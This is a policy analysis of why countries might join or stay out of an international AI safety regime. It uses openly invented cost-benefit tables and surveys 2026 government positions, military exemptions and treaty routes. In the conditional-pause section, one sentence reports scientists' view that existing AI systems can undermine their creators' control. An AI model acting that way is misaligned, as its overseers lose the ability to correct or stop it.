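The first term counts earnings after costs, because a country that loses a sale also avoids the expense of making it. The lost lead is the commercial or military advantage a country gives up if its developers must move more slowly than developers elsewhere.

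### A small exporter and a large power

Suppose a small country earns $10 billion a year from selling AI abroad and has almost no home market. A large power, with a quarter of world demand, earns $75 billion abroad and much more at home. Both sell to each foreign country in proportion to that country's demand. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| $ billion a year | Small exporter, group has 30% of world demand | Small exporter, group has 70% | Large power, group has 30% | Large power, group has 70% |
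|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost by staying out | 3 | 7 | 30 | 70 |
| Safety and technology obtained | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of compliance | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost lead | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Net gain from joining | −1 | 3 | −30 | 10 |

The small exporter and the large power both stay out if the founding group holds 30% of world demand, and both join if it holds 70%. The small exporter breaks even at 40% and the large power at 60%. The table leaves out the large power's home earnings because the country keeps them whether or not it joins.

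A founding group therefore needs big buyers more than it needs many members, because ten small exporters that buy little themselves would hardly bring it closer to 60%.

The value of the lead is the least certain figure. If the large power valued its lead at $80 billion instead of $60 billion, it would stay out even if the group had 70% of demand. But if its main rival joined at the same time, the value of the lead it would lose might fall to $10 billion, and it would gain $20 billion from joining a group with only 30% of demand. In this example, whether the rival joins matters slightly more than whether the group has 30% or 70% of demand.

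The table leaves out the proposed ban on selling chips and models to uncertified countries. If the small exporter earned all its money from chips and models, joining the 30% group would also cost it the $7 billion it earns outside the group, raising its loss from $1 billion to $8 billion. Even with a 70% group, the ban would cancel its whole gain. A group that wants early members should probably delay the export ban.

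A country that sells no AI abroad would lose no export earnings by staying out, however large the group is. Many developing countries are in this position, and they would join only for the safety and technology.

### What governments said in 2026

The United States opposes the kind of body that would run the audits. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). That week his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that he saw no reason to pause AI development or limit it through new global structures (Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). Before this month's G20 leaders' summit in Miami, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will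 ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that American officials planned to press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

Washington is more willing to deal with Beijing directly. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI risks, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthrough. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These arrangements involve no outside auditor. They suggest that the United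 States might agree to exchange some information with a rival long before it let an international body judge its laws.

China is friendlier to international rules in principle. In July President Xi Jinping called for "a consensus-based global governance framework", and in 2023 the foreign ministry supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. MIRI, which wants an agreement, collected both statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as not opposed to oversight within the UN. But China doesn't accept foreign audits or trade penalties in any of the official statements MIRI collected, and a consensus-based framework could let it block a finding against itself.

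The EU already has binding rules, and its officials present them as experience to share. In its statement to the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU asked for independent scientific evidence and warned of a race to the bottom. It did not propose that other countries adopt its rules or lose access to its market.

The Geneva meeting was the first on AI governance to bring together all 193 UN members. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part only at working level and that its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

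Developing countries don't have a single position. President Lula of Brazil called for regulation of AI and large technology companies at the General Assembly, and the leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the September call to explore an international institution. Still, the Geneva ranking suggests that market access alone would interest few developing countries. Computers, training and help setting up a regulator would probably attract more members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in Geneva for guaranteed access for developing countries.

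### Britain and the fear of losing access

Britain's government worries that safety laws would make developers withhold their models. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models under such a law, and that no country could pass one on its own. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that officials also fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

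Reynolds's argument is plausible for a small market. If a country's tests and the delay they cause cost a developer $100 million per model, and the developer would earn only $80 million from that model there, it would do better to leave. But if five such countries accepted the same tests, the developer would earn $400 million for the same $100 million and would probably stay. (These figures are also invented.) The fear of losing access is therefore a better argument for acting with other countries than for doing nothing.

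Having no law doesn't guarantee access either. Britain had no frontier AI law when the Trump administration blocked its institute's early access, or when Anthropic switched off two models in June. Requiring developers to give notice of large training runs would also be much less likely to drive them away than compulsory testing, because giving notice need not delay a release.

British policy is not entirely consistent. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), in October the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A developer that feared British regulation could find such powers more worrying than a predictable test.

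### Slowing down while rivals continue

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued in November that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, safety rules would not be worth adopting if they held back careful developers while others carried on.

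A rule that delays only the release of models slows developers less than one that also pauses development. Suppose a country's developers are six months ahead and tests hold back each release by a month. If work on the next model continues during the tests, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If all development stops during each month of testing, and developers release two models a year, the lead shrinks by two months a year and disappears after three years.

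Notifying governments of training runs does not delay development. Tests before release take some time, but a country that is months ahead can accept the delay. But a government that expects its rival to ignore a long pause has good reason to refuse one.

Tying market access to safety standards only partly answers this objection, because the United States and China have large home markets and depend less on access to foreign ones. A better answer for these two countries is to make the burdensome duties reciprocal, so that each has to accept a delay only if the other does. However, most of the technical methods for checking a rival's compliance aren't ready.

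### Whether the rules would favour the rich

David Sacks complained that a low compute threshold would help rich developers. Chinese officials make a similar appeal to poorer countries. According to Tanner and colleagues, these officials present the World AI Cooperation Organization as a partner that helps countries build their own abilities, rather than as an exclusive club.

Both concerns have some basis. A $5 million audit takes half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.5% of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. Large companies can also afford to send experts to the committees that write the standards, and those experts may recommend procedures that their employers already follow.

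Thresholds spare most small companies, and regulators could charge the rest for audits in proportion to revenue. The standards could also specify what a company has to achieve, such as keeping its model's parameters safe from theft, and let it choose the method, so that a cheaper system would pass if it worked.

An import ban could hurt poorer countries even if the standards were fair. Participants in the July forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. If China had no certificate, a poor country would have to give up some of those models to join, while a rich one could pay for alternatives. Limiting the ban to paid access to the largest models would reduce this harm, because local companies could still download and run smaller models. The group could also give poorer members several years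 before the ban applied to them, though trade law makes it risky to favour some countries over others.

#### Who writes the rules

The UN's scientific panel on AI attributes the gap between rich and poor countries partly to their unequal ability to influence how AI develops. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If votes were allocated by computing power, almost every other government would have to accept decisions made by these two.

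The governing board could reserve seats for poorer states, but a seat is of limited use to a government that can't afford experts to read the documents. The organisation should therefore pay for advisers who answer to those governments.

Countries that buy AI systems also have some influence. Several participants in the forum saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. If those governments agreed on conditions of sale, a developer would have to consider their combined market, even if none of the countries could build a frontier model.

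Founding members will write the first rules, and countries that join later may have to accept them. To make this fairer, the founders could publish the entry conditions in advance and reopen the standards each time membership doubles.

### Military systems

Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence systems out of their scheme. Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty should ideally cover military models too, whether companies or governments develop them. Excluding military models would let a state comply in public while training its most dangerous model in a military laboratory.

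Military inspections, however, would probably keep the leading states from joining. The Trump administration wants fewer outside limits on its own use of AI, and a June 2026 memorandum orders an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. The administration seems very unlikely to accept restrictions from foreign auditors.

Civilian rules would still cover a good deal of military AI, because armed forces use commercial models. If a company has to report a training run and test the model before selling it, it must do so whether or not an army later adapts the model. The exemption should therefore cover military use and work inside military facilities, but a defence contract alone should not exempt a company's training run.

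Governments can deal with some military risks separately. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement does not limit what armed forces may build, and he mentioned no way of checking that either side complies.

### Three other routes

| Route | What a state accepts at the start | Main reason to join | Could it begin without the United States and China? |
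|---|---|---|---|
| A small group that expands later | Common rules and audits of one another's regulators | Shared tests, a say in the rules and later a larger market | Yes |
| Inspections modelled on nuclear safeguards | Monitoring of its developers and data centres by an international agency | Advanced chips and shared research | Joint testing could; control over chips would need at least the United States |
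| A treaty with a conditional pause | Audits, and a promise to stop if they find unacceptable risk | Assurance that rivals will stop too | Only on paper |

#### A small group that expands

Two groups formed in the past year, and both grew quickly. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners joined at its June summit, bringing the total to 24. China's World AI Cooperation Organization attracted slightly more founding members, but none from the West and few from Africa.

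Neither group audits its members, and both probably grew quickly because they asked for so little. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, and Tanner and colleagues report that several forum participants wondered what the group offered without a public framework or roadmap. Participants described the Chinese organisation as more about optics than clear commitments.

Pax Silica members seem to want secure access to technology. After the American government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, many of them sought reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models. A safety group without the United States could not give them that reassurance, but it could offer more bargaining power with developers and shared tests, which would save each member the cost of its own.

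Germany and the EU belong to Pax Silica and also supported the September call to explore an oversight institution, so governments don't yet have to choose between American technology and international rules. Washington could still force them to choose. At the June summit, State Department official Jacob Helberg rejected global governance and urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead, through partnerships among free-market economies (Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

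A small group could begin with notices of training runs, joint tests and audits of one another's regulators, which are useful even with few members. On the invented figures above, closing the market would start to attract small exporters only once members held 40% of world demand. The founders could sign a framework convention, a treaty that states general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UN's climate convention as an example. The market condition could be added in one of the later protocols.

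#### Inspections like those for nuclear energy

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor individual companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them, whereas Trager and colleagues' organisation would mostly examine governments. Belfield's agency would also promote research and share AI's benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a separate agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules.

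Belfield would build the system gradually. National AI safety institutes would first test models and share results. Governments would then agree on common safeguards, and the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres only after that. The IAEA's early safeguards also applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The IAEA now has 178 member states, but the nuclear system took decades to build.

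Critics of the comparison say that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Belfield replies that tests will produce evidence about the danger, but testers have produced plenty since 2024, and the United States has become more hostile to a global body. Critics also say that software is much less tangible than uranium. Belfield replies that frontier training needs enormous physical equipment. This holds for the largest runs, but he accepts that his case would weaken if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for computing power, which has been happening. To the objection that the IAEA itself failed, he replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful.

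How strongly an offer of chips would encourage countries to join depends on how much they want the chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own supply. But Chinese developers still do most of their frontier training on foreign chips, so access probably has some value to them.

The United States isn't currently offering China that exchange. In November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. For access to chips to work as a reward for good regulation, Washington would have to relax its controls once China was certified, but Bessent described Trump's position on chips as a "very firm line".

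#### A treaty with a conditional pause

Governments that disagree about the danger might still agree on what to do if it appears. Under Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, audits would begin immediately for models above a compute threshold. If the AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

Such a promise should look cheap to a government that doubts it will ever need to pause. Suppose a pause would cost a country $200 billion. If its government sees a 5% chance of ever needing one, the expected cost is $10 billion. At a 50% chance, the expected cost rises to $100 billion, but the government also has much more reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule.

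The difficulty comes later, when a test result calls for a pause, because the country with the most advanced model has the most to lose from pausing and the strongest reason to dispute the result. The treaty should therefore specify the tests, and the results that trigger a pause, before anyone knows which country's model will fail. Even then, governments may argue about whether a result counts. Some of the scientists behind the Beijing statement already think that existing systems can undermine their creators' control, but no government has stopped development in response.

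Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China took part. Without them, members could promise to pause, but most frontier development would continue elsewhere. If only one joined, it would be agreeing to stop while its main rival continued.

The testing talks between Washington and Beijing might be a more realistic starting point. Some treaty advocates think two states could reach an agreement sooner than many could, and the two governments could use these talks to define which incidents they must report and which test results would worry them both. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December. The UN dialogue's next session, the only one left in its current mandate, is in New York in May 2027.
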